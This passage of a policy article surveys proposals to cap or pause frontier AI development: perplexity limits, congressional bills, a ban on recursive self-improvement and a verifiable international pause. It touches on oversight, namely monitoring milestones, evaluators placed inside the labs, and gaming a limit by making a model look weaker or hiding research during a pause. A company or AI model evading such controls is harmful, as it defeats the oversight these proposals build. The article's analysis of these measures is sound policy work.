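The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026) reports that OpenAI has tracked this score privately since at least 2019. Since GPT-3.5, the company has tested its models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, and models began solving open mathematical problems once it fell to about 0.76. If the loss is measured with natural logarithms, perplexity fell from about 2.7 to 2.1. A small change in the score can therefore accompany a large change in what models can do.

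On November 30, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman called for a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, with safeguards required before each step up (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*). Companies would not cross the first limit until their methods for monitoring AI behaviour had reached a concrete milestone. In their essay, Altman and Brockman do not name an outside body that would check compliance.

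Perplexity is attractive because a company can measure it as soon as pretraining ends, before training the model to act as an agent. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on December 4 with Anthropic's own figures. His two main objections were that each company tests its models on its own code, so the scores aren't comparable, and that a company close to the limit could choose harder code to make its model appear weaker.

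An outside body could probably fix that problem by keeping a secret set of code and testing every company's models on it. It would have to calculate the loss per character, because different models split text into fragments of different lengths.

Kaplan's other, more serious objection is that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to put more effort into reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". GPT-4o and o1 both have a loss of about 0.904, but they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's capability index. If this is the index Anthropic uses to track its own progress, the 15.5-point difference is as much as its models gained in a year before Claude Opus 4.5. Perplexity doesn't reflect any of this improvement, because it happened after pretraining.

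Like a restriction on one model, a perplexity limit would therefore let companies shift their effort to whatever the rule leaves out. It could still be useful alongside other limits, such as a cap on compute for reinforcement learning. Kaplan also wants evaluators based inside the companies, which would help with any measure that companies could manipulate.

### Proposals in the US Congress

Amodei's second essay also sets out principles for legislation, which Lifland quotes. Companies would have to assess the risks each time they start training a new frontier model or deploying it internally. Government agencies or licensed organisations would test the models, and evaluators with roughly the same access as employees would work inside the companies. The government could block a training run, internal use or a public release.

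*The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December. None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models, and none would override stronger state laws. Representative Lori Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act sets no binding federal safety standards. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a company releases an advanced model, but would do little about research the company does with the model before then.

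The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft with one Republican backer, deals with the pace most directly. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. But most of its measures would take effect 18 months after passage. If Congress passed it in January 2027, they would start in July 2028, after OpenAI's target date for an automated researcher and probably after the date by which the AI Futures Project expects AI to be able to take over AI research.

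A limit on the growth of capabilities also needs a unit, and the choice of unit can change what the limit means. Ord gives the example of chess, where ratings have risen roughly in a straight line. The ratings are logarithmic, so 100 extra points multiply a program's odds of beating a given opponent by about 1.8. A rule that allowed 100 extra points a year would let the odds grow exponentially, while a rule that allowed the odds to rise by a fixed amount each year would permit a smaller rating gain every year. AI research has no agreed measure of progress on which to base a limit.

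In September, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development. *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (Reason, 2026) reports that Casar has since called a narrower ban on recursive self-improvement a priority for the next Congress.

The scope of a ban on recursive self-improvement would depend on how the term is defined. Under Ord's definition, the ban would outlaw things AI companies have done for years, such as using AI to speed up the calculations on their chips, while under Anthropic's it would allow anything short of full automation. Amodei presents the waiting period as a way to draw a line between these extremes. Someone would still have to decide which models count as new, but not when assistance becomes self-improvement.

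### A joint pause

Fortune (2026) reported in June that Anthropic was urging an industry-wide pause in AI development. Amodei's position in November differed, at least in emphasis. In the second essay, he calls stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first and because the benefits are great. He also says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. Given these views, Anthropic would not accept a pause that left Chinese companies free to continue, and a pause that included them would need a way to check that everyone had stopped.

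The tools to measure and limit the pace of AI development don't exist yet. The AI company employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate pause. Chan and colleagues recommend more oversight of the data centres where companies automate AI research, including ways to pause particular workloads. They also recommend research on verifying international agreements.

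A large pretraining run is relatively easy to detect because it occupies thousands of chips for months. Experiments, post-training and improvements to a model's harness are much easier to hide. A company that secretly kept its AI researchers working during a pause could come out of it with a large lead, and the stronger the feedback loop, the greater the incentive to cheat. The metrics for compute use could help, because software can sort the jobs on a cluster by type. But if the company runs that software itself, a pause agreement would still depend partly on the company's honesty.

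The AI Futures Project wants to pause before all the tools are ready. Lifland argues that companies should stop AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try to negotiate an international slowdown. If the talks failed and China seemed determined to race, development would resume, but only as fast as needed to avoid losing to China. The group thinks making superintelligence safe will take many years. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the group's plan would delay superintelligence until 2040.

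### The costs of slowing down

Amodei says American frontier companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. A six-week delay is between an eighth and a quarter of that lead. If only American companies adopted the 60-to-90-day wait, Lifland's estimates of two to five months suggest the wait could use up most of a six-month lead. The danger of rivals catching up is therefore a strong argument against long delays by one country alone, but a weak one against Anthropic's present measures. Lifland draws the same conclusion about long delays, which is why the AI Futures Project wants an agreement with China.

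Competition between American companies is a more immediate problem. Altman and Brockman wrote that OpenAI paused the training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". A company will find it hard to pause repeatedly unless its rivals do too, and a law could require them all to pause.

But such a law would give a government great power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed mechanism could let the government slow research at every company except one it favours. Amodei wants a well-defined administrative process to prevent arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that any process can avoid disputed judgment calls while the science of assessing AI risk is so immature, but would still rather have governments decide than let companies weigh the risks of their own products.

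Slowing AI development could also delay cures for diseases. Amodei, whose father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, a delay of even a few months would cause many deaths. Waiting until 2040 would cause far more, and could be justified only if the risk of going faster is very large and the extra years would reduce it.
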